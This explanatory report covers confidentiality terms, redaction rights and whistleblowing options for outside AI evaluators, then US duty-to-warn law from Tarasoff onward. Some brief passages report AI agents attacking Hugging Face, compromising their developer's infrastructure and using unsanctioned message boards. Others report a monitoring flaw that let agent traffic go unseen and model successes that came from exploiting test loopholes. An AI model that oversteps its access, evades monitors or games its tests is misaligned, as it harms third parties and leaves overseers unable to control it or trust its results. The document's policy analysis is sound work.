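# Whistleblowing and the duty to warn in confidential AI evaluations

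## What is the problem when an evaluator thinks a secret finding must get out?

An outside AI evaluation is a test of an AI model, or an inspection of the company that builds it, by people who do not work for that company. The field uses "evaluation" broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies with the most advanced models, applies it to any activity that measures or analyses AI systems and the organisations that run them. Here, "developer" means the company under examination, and "evaluator" means both the individual who does the testing and the organisation that employs them. Much of the problem arises because that individual and that organisation can want different things.

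OpenAI has used external testing since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes three forms: outside teams run their own tests on an early version of a model, outside teams review the developer's methods, or experts in a subject such as biology work with the model directly and score how much help it gives. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release. They usually reached it over a remote connection.

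A newer form of evaluation, the embedded assessment, gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026. One staff member of METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks probing the systems that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for the company's first round.

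### What an evaluator learns

Even a remote tester learns a good deal. OpenAI reports that organisations testing for biological and hacking risks work with models both with and without their safeguards, because the safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. Some testers get a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. A tester who questions such a model about a pathogen may end up with a transcript that is itself dangerous.

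Evaluators who work on site learn more, some of it by accident. While working at Anthropic, METR found a monitoring flaw in which changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and caused the monitors to ignore it. Charnock and colleagues write that embedded evaluators may also overhear conversations, see systems outside the agreed scope, or hear staff describe concerns they have never raised with management.

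METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know what it can do, when the tests take place or which developer made it, and they refer to it by an animal codename even when both speakers know the real name. METR warns its staff that even confirming a lack of access can reveal information, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination. These practices prevent leaks, but they also leave a researcher who has a worrying result with few colleagues to discuss it with.

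### Why developers ask for secrecy

Some of the secrecy protects trade secrets. An evaluator can learn how a company trains its models and how its engineers approach problems, both of which a competitor would value. Some of it protects security, because a report on an unfixed flaw in a monitoring system shows attackers what to exploit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems evaluators find before they are published. In biology, the evidence itself can be dangerous, since the clearest proof that a model gives usable instructions is a copy of those instructions.

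A finding can also damage the developer's reputation. Charnock and colleagues imagine an evaluator who discovers that a monitoring system the developer had publicly vouched for missed unauthorised activity. A frank written finding can surface in court, and they cite a federal order that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They think developers will largely have to accept this kind of risk, because people would have no reason to trust an assessment that could never embarrass anyone. That seems right, but a reader of the published report cannot easily tell whether something was cut for security or to avoid embarrassment.

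Evaluators and developers try to settle this beforehand in a release policy, which sets out which findings may be released, to whom and with whose consent. The policy often includes a redaction right, the developer's contractual power to remove information from the evaluator's report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that this right should cover security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party material, but never a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. Even under Amodei's narrow version, it can be hard to decide what counts as security-sensitive. Step-by-step instructions for growing a pathogen plainly do, but a statement that the model can supply them might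 too, because a would-be attacker could learn from it which model to try.

Developers can mostly set the terms of outside evaluations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that the leading companies largely control what outsiders assess, who runs the tests and what the public sees. Testing depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also noted in July. Legislators have slowly begun to change this. Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, while California's law of September 2026 creates an official status for verification organisations but does not require developers to use one. For now, an evaluation organisation that falls out with a developer may lose its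 access and therefore its chance to catch the next problem.

Secure computing offers another way to handle mistrust. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that runs code on data the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code the enclave is running, so that each side can check the program before handing anything over. Suppose two rival companies, or two states, agree to keep their models below some level of biological capability. Each wants proof about the other's model, but neither will hand over its own, and a state may be just as unwilling to reveal test questions that draw on classified knowledge of weapons. In principle, an enclave could run the questions on the model and reveal only a pass or a fail.

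States already worry that human inspectors will disclose secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that under international nuclear safeguards, a state must consent to each inspector, in part to protect industrial secrets. With the enclave, no inspector would have seen anything. This would reduce or eliminate the possibility that a person who knows a finding will disclose it outside the release policy.

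### Four ways to act on a finding

"Whistleblowing" covers acts that differ greatly in what they reveal and to whom. The most contained is raising the concern internally, with a manager at the evaluation organisation or someone at the developer. Escalation means passing an unresolved concern to someone with more authority, and it can reach senior people without revealing the secret to anyone new outside the two organisations. In its current pilot at OpenAI, the nonprofit lab Transluce can take disputes as far as a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Developers also have their own internal channels. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that presses AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, rated OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among the leading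 companies.

Reporting to an authority means taking the finding to a public body, such as a regulator, the police or a government testing institute. The institute may already be familiar with the model. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute among those who tested OpenAI's models for biological and chemical risks. But an institute that knows about a problem may still be unable to stop a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that companies have no obligation to listen to the bodies that test for them.

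A person who warns the public through a journalist, a post or testimony chooses the wording and can leave out nearly all the details. "A developer is about to release a model that I believe is dangerous" contains no recipe and perhaps no trade secret, though it may well breach a confidentiality agreement.

Leaking documents means handing over records such as transcripts, internal reports and messages. The person who leaks them loses control over which details get out, and a transcript that proves a finding about a pathogen could also show a reader how to use it. Copying files out of a developer's systems may also break laws that speaking does not. People often leak documents and make public statements together, but they can do either alone, by giving documents to one journalist who never publishes them or by warning the public without releasing any documents.

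Software security has an established practice of treating disclosure to different recipients separately. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, distinguishes between telling the vendor, telling official bodies such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and telling the public. It also reserves OpenAI's freedom to go to third parties without the vendor's consent. Evaluators who sign OpenAI's published confidentiality terms, however, need the company's written approval to publish or disclose their research findings on unreleased models.

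### Permission, obligation and protection

Permission, obligation and protection are separate legal questions about any disclosure. A disclosure is permitted if no contract or statute forbids it, or if a statute overrides the contract that does. It is obligatory if silence would break the law. A duty to warn is a legal obligation to alert someone to a danger learned of in confidence. The broader duty to protect requires reasonable steps against the danger, such as a warning. A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids retaliation, and it must meet conditions on who speaks, what the report contains and who receives it.

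An evaluator can have permission to disclose a finding, protection for doing so, or an obligation to do so without having the other two. If a contract allows an evaluator to report to a regulator, the employer may still be free to dismiss them for it. Whistleblower statutes typically protect people who disclose without requiring anyone to disclose. An obligation can bring permission with it. OpenAI's published terms let the recipient of a secret disclose what a law or a court order requires, so if the law imposes a duty to warn, those terms permit the warning. Protection for an employee may also leave their organisation exposed, since a law that stops an evaluation organisation from firing its employee does not require the developer to invite that organisation back.

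### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, an employee of an evaluation organisation tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen. The employee writes up the finding, but the developer disputes its severity, uses its redaction right to remove it from the report, and plans to release the model in ten days.

The deadline is realistic. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. METR had preliminary results for GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

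The developer need not be acting in bad faith, either, because test results depend heavily on how the test is set up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of setups that understate a model's abilities and setups that overstate them. In hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising a model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved its performance by up to 59%, so a test with a low limit can understate a danger. METR's first results for GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The figure fell to about 6 hours after reviewers threw out the successes that came from exploiting loopholes in the tests.

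In biology, an evaluator also has to consider who the model would help. OpenAI asks its expert panels to compare the help a model would give a novice with the help it would give someone like themselves, and a model could impress a virologist but be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The developer may also have changed the safeguards since the test. According to Transformer, the UK institute could not properly check the final configuration of GPT-5.5 before its release. An evaluator in that position knows what one version did but has to guess what the released version will do. The developer knows more about its own product, but it also has a financial stake in the release date.

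The employee might be wrong, and has ten days. They could accept the redaction and ask for a line in the report saying that the developer's cuts affected its conclusions, if the agreement allows one, as Transluce's does. They could use the time to argue their case about severity, by running more tests or asking a second organisation to repeat them. They could also escalate to their own director, who could go to the developer's head of safety or its board. The director may refuse, perhaps for the reasonable concern that the organisation could also lose access to every later model.

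Outside the agreed channels, the employee could go to a government body, with or without telling the employer, but would have to decide how much of the finding to disclose. They could publicly call for the release to be delayed without giving a technical reason, which would keep the dangerous instructions secret but give listeners almost nothing to judge by. They could give the transcript to a journalist, who could judge the claim better but would then have the dangerous instructions. Or they could wait for the release and repeat the test on the public version. At least one set of terms that OpenAI has published lets researchers write up such results for non-commercial purposes, but by then anyone else could be asking the model the same questions.

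## What do today's evaluation agreements let an evaluator say?

What the employee in the hypothetical case may do with the pathogen finding depends first on the agreement their organisation signed. The terms of such agreements became somewhat less restrictive during 2026. Several developers gave up the right to approve an evaluator's text, and some evaluators gained the right to tell readers when cuts had weakened a report. But developers mostly kept control over the evidence, and none of the published terms discussed below lets an individual evaluator release an urgent finding on their own judgement.

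### The standard contract

In November 2025 OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. In one, where the evaluator is the "Supplier", the evaluator either keeps the right to use its results for research and teaching or gets it back from OpenAI under a licence. The second option implies that OpenAI sometimes owns the findings. Ownership makes little practical difference, because either way the evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing anything.

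The agreement defines confidential information very broadly, to include the evaluator's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology. If OpenAI blocked a paper, the evaluator might therefore breach the agreement by explaining which clause OpenAI had relied on. The evaluator also promises not to disclose any of this "to others", which includes government testing institutes as well as journalists.

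A model's launch only partly loosens these terms. Outputs of a "non-public model" are confidential if the model is still not public on the date the evaluator proposes to publish, and the definition covers each version and snapshot of a model. OpenAI would presumably never release the helpful-only version that biology testers sometimes use, so a transcript from that version could stay confidential long after the ordinary version was released. If the employee found the pathogen problem in the helpful-only version, they could not publish the original evidence even after the ordinary version's release.

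Another excerpt seems to come from a different contract, since it calls the evaluator the "Receiving Party". Its duty of secrecy lapses after two years, except for trade secrets. The evaluator may make disclosures that the law requires, but must try to limit them, seek confidential treatment for them and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. These conditions suit a subpoena but are a poor fit for an evaluator who has no legal duty to speak and wants to approach a regulator quietly within ten days.

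OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also says it never ties payment to an assessment's results, and it points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular published after such a review. The publicly known cuts look modest. When a reader asked what was missing from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions.

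This kind of contract is still in use. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement. It told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the evaluation because METR had received sensitive information (METR, 2026). Lawyers can check for trade secrets and engineers can check for errors, but it is harder to see what a communications team adds to either task. Its involvement gives readers some reason to wonder whether OpenAI was also protecting its image.

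### The evaluator's own employer

An evaluation organisation may add its own confidentiality rules. METR described its policy in February 2026. The policy has six levels and uses animal codenames, and it covers METR's funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as models. For each evaluation of an unreleased model, METR makes a private copy of its code, and only the researchers on that evaluation can generate or read the model's answers. Under rules like these, the employee could not show the pathogen transcript to a trusted colleague on another project.

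METR also tells its staff not to base comments about developers on non-public information. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model more capable than another's. They should avoid saying that no company has anything close to some ability, except in official communication. Even a public warning that an unnamed developer is about to release a dangerous model would break these rules, because the speaker could only know it from private work.

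New METR staff practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, and uses automated monitoring to detect unauthorised access to data, so a researcher who copied files might well set off an alert. There are good reasons for these precautions: developers would be unlikely to share unreleased models with an organisation that leaked, and the same measures protect dangerous transcripts from theft. But METR's published account, which it describes as high-level, covers preventing leaks and includes no procedure for a researcher who comes to believe that confidential information should be disclosed.

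### Publishing without the developer's approval

METR obtained looser terms for a pilot in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR showed the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, to notify them rather than to seek their approval, and made some minor edits in response.

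The companies could not delete a conclusion, but they could withhold the facts that would have made it convincing. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. This test would also work badly for accidental discoveries. If METR's staff had accidentally found a danger unrelated to the report's subject, a company could have cut it without affecting the conclusions, and METR would not have had to mention the cut.

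A company could also withdraw for any reason until it approved some non-public information for inclusion, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. A reader who sees four names in the report therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. In the hypothetical case, the developer could have read the private report on the pathogen finding and withdrawn the same day.

METR wrote openly that its dependence on good relationships with the companies influenced both its acceptance of the silent exit and its "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a weak claim is often good editing. But METR made these choices as an organisation, so a researcher who disagreed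 with one would have had to persuade their own employer before anyone argued with a developer.

In August, OpenAI let outsiders investigate a multi-day attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where explicitly noted. Readers can infer that OpenAI had a right to redact and that the investigators did not think it had hidden anything else that mattered. The statement does not indicate the grounds on which OpenAI could redact material.

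The limits on scope probably mattered more than the redactions. Redwood Research explained that the agreement limited the investigators to how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in connection with the attack. Almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has since said in a conference presentation that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigation covered neither. To their credit, the investigators disclosed these limits, but a statement about redactions applies only to what they examined.

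Anthropic tried a different arrangement in February. It gave METR the full version of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version. This lets an outsider who has seen the hidden material comment on the decision to hide it. The public still has to trust the reviewer, but that is better than having to rely on the developer alone.

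### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators more freedom. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Constantin reported that OpenAI then published a list of principles and priorities by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. OpenAI wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions, but developers could request redactions.

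In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies' main worry was that people working inside their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. Possible remedies included having the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

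The worry is reasonable, particularly when both companies are seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars. A ban on simultaneous work addresses it more directly than observers would, without affecting the published report. With a colleague there as an observer, an employee who had doubts about a model would also be unlikely to share them with an evaluator.

Another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. For example, OpenAI wants assessors to answer whether its training methods reward deception, and a persuasive answer would have to describe those methods.

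Stan (2026) relayed the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. A new firm may well misread a result, so there is a case for checking its draft, but a right to refuse sign-off goes well beyond correcting mistakes. In September, Anthropic had named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator, and Stan does not say which of these terms apply to Faculty.

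OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. According to Reuters' sources, both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, which states that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the developer's consent. That would be far more permissive than anything OpenAI has published. This is hard to assess without the contract's wording, because much would depend on which details it covers and under what conditions.

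### OpenAI's November agreements

The protocols that OpenAI announced for its first four assessors cover disputes, conversations with employees, cooling-off periods for conflicts of interest, and "responsible disclosure periods" around publication. The terms were not the same for all four.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. It takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

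The first restriction is very broad, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it does not explain in its announcement who prevails if it refuses a request. The second restriction would stop the employee in the hypothetical case almost completely. Their finding concerns an unreleased model, and a warning is most useful before release.

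Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. According to the terms quoted in commentator Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is close to the limit Amodei proposed. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. This agreement is clearly better than a contract whose terms are secret.

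Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. (OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", which is unrelated to hardware attestation.) If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because casual remarks may be wrong, but it also lets OpenAI see, before publication, what its employees have told the evaluators.

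A further condition matters more for whistleblowing. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An OpenAI engineer therefore could not safely tell Apollo's team about a danger in confidence, even though the team is in the same building and understands the subject.

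The other two agreements have very different purposes. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings to be published along the way. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and mentioned a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

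Critics mainly objected that this fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees show evaluators what they have missed. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the August investigators until the company dismissed him in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

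OpenAI answered that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Ahmad stressed that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomed a voluntary programme with credible partners but insisted that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

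### What happens to an urgent finding

Many of these terms include a delay before publication. Waiting makes sense when publication would help attackers and the developer is working on a fix, but much less sense when the developer disputes that there is a problem and is about to release the model.

Transluce's agreement comes closest to providing for that situation. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly if going through its OpenAI contact and the company's executives is not enough. The committee could therefore see a pathogen transcript that the public never would. But Transluce describes this direct route as one for disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions. Its announcement sets no deadline for a reply, so one could come after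 the remaining ten days had passed, and it does not commit the committee to delaying a release.

The route also belongs to Transluce as an organisation, just as the right to explain redactions belongs to Apollo as an organisation. Neither organisation's published terms give staff a right to bypass a director who wants to drop the matter. Transluce might well support an employee in that position, but the employee would be relying on its goodwill.

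No clause preserving the right to report a danger to a public authority appears in OpenAI's contract excerpts, Transluce's account of its pilot, or METR's summary of its own pilot terms. The unpublished parts of the contracts could contain one, and a statute might override a contract that lacks one. But an employee who has read only the published terms would have good reason to assume that reporting a danger to a regulator would breach the contract.

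### The terms side by side

A dash marks a point on which the accounts discussed above give no term.

| Arrangement | Developer's control over publication | What readers learn about cuts | Exit or escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard contract (2025 excerpts) | Written approval before any disclosure | Depends on OpenAI's approval | Disclosure required by law, in one version |
| METR's pilot with four developers (early 2026) | Approval of non-public facts, but not of the text | A note if METR judges a cut highly relevant | Developer can leave silently before approving any facts |
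| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (August 2026) | Redaction, within a narrow scope | A statement on whether the cuts mattered | – |
| Anthropic's practice, as described in October 2026 | Sign-off on reports by new firms only | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI (from December 2026) | Redaction requests for non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Transluce can say if cuts affected its conclusions | Safety committee of the foundation's board |
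| Apollo Research at OpenAI (from November 2026) | Redaction requests for confidential information, but not for unfavourable findings as such | Apollo can explain the effect of cuts | – |

Much of the contract language behind this table is not public. OpenAI has released only excerpts of its standard terms, and METR has released only extracts and paraphrases of its internal confidentiality policy. Transluce's announcement is a summary that omits how long OpenAI may delay a report while fixing a problem. The contract that Reuters saw is known only from a one-sentence description.

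## When must a therapist break a patient's confidence to prevent harm?

The best-known American example of a law that overrides a promise of secrecy applies to psychotherapists. In most US states, a therapist who believes that a patient is going to seriously hurt a particular person must act, even if that means revealing what the patient said. The rule grew out of a 1969 killing in Berkeley, California. Lawyers and psychiatrists have argued ever since about whether the rule prevents violence or causes more of it.

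### What happened to Tatiana Tarasoff

The leading decision is the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The court was deciding only whether Tarasoff's parents could sue, so it took the facts from their complaints, which had not yet been tested at trial.

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be observed in a mental hospital, and Moore asked the campus police to help. Officers took Poddar into custody, but he seemed rational to them, and they let him go after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff.

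Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then overruled him. Powelson asked the police to return Moore's letter, told staff to destroy all copies of it along with Moore's therapy notes, and ordered them not to have Poddar confined. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and on 27 October, shortly after her return, he went to her house and killed her.

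Moore consulted colleagues and went to an authority, which is roughly what the employee in the hypothetical pathogen case would probably try first. The authority looked into the matter briefly and was reassured, and then Moore's superior closed it.

### From a duty to warn to a duty to protect

The trial court dismissed the case, and the parents appealed. In its first ruling, *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must give a warning when the therapist determines, or should determine, that a warning is essential to avert a danger arising from a patient's condition. The court based this mainly on the relationship between therapist and patient. It added that the "bungled" attempt to confine Poddar might have discouraged him from further therapy and made him more dangerous. If so, the court said, the therapists had helped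 create the danger and owed a warning for that reason too.

The court reheard the case and replaced this ruling in 1976. Therapists now had to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that could mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, notifying the police, or taking some other step. The broader wording gave therapists more choice, but the defendants could still be liable. They had told the police, but the parents could argue that reasonable care had required more.

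Under the common law, people generally have no duty to control what someone else does or to warn those whom that person might hurt. Courts make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim. Earlier California cases had involved both relationships, but the California Supreme Court thought one was enough. It noted that courts already held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. It also relied on a federal case in which the Veterans Administration had placed a psychiatric patient on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's history. The patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her, and the federal court held the agency liable.

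The campus police had heard about the threat and had briefly held Poddar, who made it. They had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with either her or Poddar. Knowing about a danger was therefore not enough to create the duty, which makes *Tarasoff* harder to extend to other people who learn dangerous secrets. Whether an expert hired by the party under assessment has the right kind of relationship is a separate question.

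The court treated foreseeability as the most important factor in deciding whether a duty exists, and it described the person the therapist must protect as the "foreseeable victim". The defendants wanted to limit the duty to cases in which the therapist knows the victim's identity, but the court refused to set a fixed rule. It said that a therapist need not always question the patient or investigate, but that sometimes "a moment's reflection" will reveal who is in danger.

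The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court answered that it required only the ordinary skill of the profession, and that these therapists had predicted the killing. It considered some unnecessary warnings acceptable because other warnings might save lives.

The court accepted that therapy depends on confidentiality and that patients often voice threats they will never carry out, so therapists should not routinely report such threats. But it held that confidentiality must give way when a life is at risk, writing that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Even then, a therapist should disclose only what is necessary to avert the danger, and should do it discreetly.

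In finding an obligation to disclose, the court relied partly on a 1965 statute that removes the courtroom privilege for a patient's communications if the patient is dangerous and disclosure is necessary to prevent harm. In a footnote, it quoted two legal scholars who conceded that the statute gave therapists a right to disclose but did not oblige them to. The statute did show, however, that the legislature had not treated confidentiality as paramount.

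Moore argued that he had to obey Powelson once Powelson had overruled him, a defence that an employee of an evaluation organisation might also raise. The parents replied that his duty to people in danger came before his duty to his superior. The court declined to rule on this because the complaints did not specify the date or terms of Powelson's order, or what authority he had over Moore's patients. The most famous duty-to-warn case therefore does not settle what an employee should do when the director wants to drop the matter.

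### The argument that warnings cause violence

Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because the therapists had predicted the killing. He would not have held therapists liable for failing to predict violence that their colleagues would have foreseen, because he thought such liability would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". He also doubted that therapists should have to do more than tell the police.

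Justice Clark, joined by Justice McComb, rejected the duty altogether. He argued that a California mental health statute already forbade the disclosure, and that the legislature was better placed than a court to weigh the interests involved. But his main argument was that without a promise of secrecy, some potentially violent people would avoid treatment, and those who did come would hide the thoughts that most needed treating. He also argued that giving a warning could destroy the trust that therapy depends on.

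Clark thought these harms would affect a very large group, because many patients make threats but few carry them out. Therapists would have to guess which ones would, and would pay damages if they wrongly stayed silent. To protect themselves, they would warn too often or have harmless patients locked up. He expected the duty to produce "a net increase in violence".

Clark cited an example of how badly psychiatrists predict violence. They had judged 989 people too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals, but a Supreme Court decision forced the state to move them there anyway. In the following year, only seven did or threatened anything serious enough to be sent back to maximum security. This is good evidence that psychiatrists overpredict danger, but weaker evidence about a patient like Poddar, both because he had announced a plan to kill a particular person and because many of the 989 were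 still in hospital during that year.

The majority found the prediction of harm to therapy speculative. Lawyers had made a similar prediction in an earlier case about compelled disclosure, and the court saw no sign that it had come true. It also noted that therapists had been working for years under the 1965 exception for dangerous patients. But that exception concerned what a court could hear, and a patient might reasonably care more about a therapist calling the police. Neither side had direct evidence about what a duty to warn would do.

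### California narrows the duty

In *Hedlund v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court extended the duty to people close to the intended victim, in this case a child who was sitting next to his mother when a psychologist's patient shot her. The legislature responded by limiting therapists' liability in section 43.92 of the California Civil Code, which began as a bill in 1985. A therapist can be liable for failing to predict a patient's violence or protect others from it only if the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim". This moved the law close to Mosk's position. It also left out dangers to the public at large, so a rule with the same wording would not cover the pathogen finding, where nobody could name the people at risk.

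The California Court of Appeal's *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004) tested the requirement that the patient communicate the threat. David Goldstein was treating Geno Colello, a former Los Angeles police officer who was distraught that his ex-girlfriend had a new partner. In June 2001 Colello told his father that he was considering harming the man. The father told Goldstein, who arranged for Colello to enter a hospital that evening. The hospital's psychiatrist discharged Colello the next day, although Goldstein had urged the psychiatrist to keep him through the weekend. The day after his discharge, Colello killed the new partner, Keith Ewing, whom nobody had warned, and then himself.

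The trial court ruled for Goldstein because the threat had reached him through Colello's father. The Court of Appeal reversed, holding that a message from a close relative counts as the patient's own communication if the relative passes it on to help the treatment. The duty arises if the information leads the therapist to believe that the patient poses a serious risk of grave injury to someone. The court did not decide whether Goldstein had owed Ewing a warning, since Goldstein might have thought that Colello was a danger only to himself. In the companion case, *Ewing v. Northridge Hosp. Med Center*, the court explained that a jury needs no expert witness to decide what a therapist actually believed. Because the duty depends on that belief, a therapist who never asks about violence may never incur it.

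Lawmakers also kept adjusting what a therapist has to do. Under the original statute, a therapist discharged the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. According to *Back to the Past in California*, an article in a psychiatry and law journal, this was meant to be only one way of meeting the duty. The California Legislature's *AB 733* (2006) rewrote the provision as an immunity for therapists who take both steps. Its *SB 1134* (2012) then renamed the duty from "warn and protect" to "protect", and the California Civil Code now specifies that the change was not substantive.

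According to *No duty to warn in California* (2014), a therapist who tells the victim and the police about a threat is safe from a civil lawsuit. A therapist who thinks a warning would make the patient more dangerous can protect the victim in some other way, and is liable only if someone proves that the alternative was negligent. *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, by the therapists' association CAMFT, explains a separate California rule. Licensed psychotherapists must report to the local police, within 24 hours, any patient who makes a serious threat of violence, even if they do not warn the victim.

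### Must, may, or no rule

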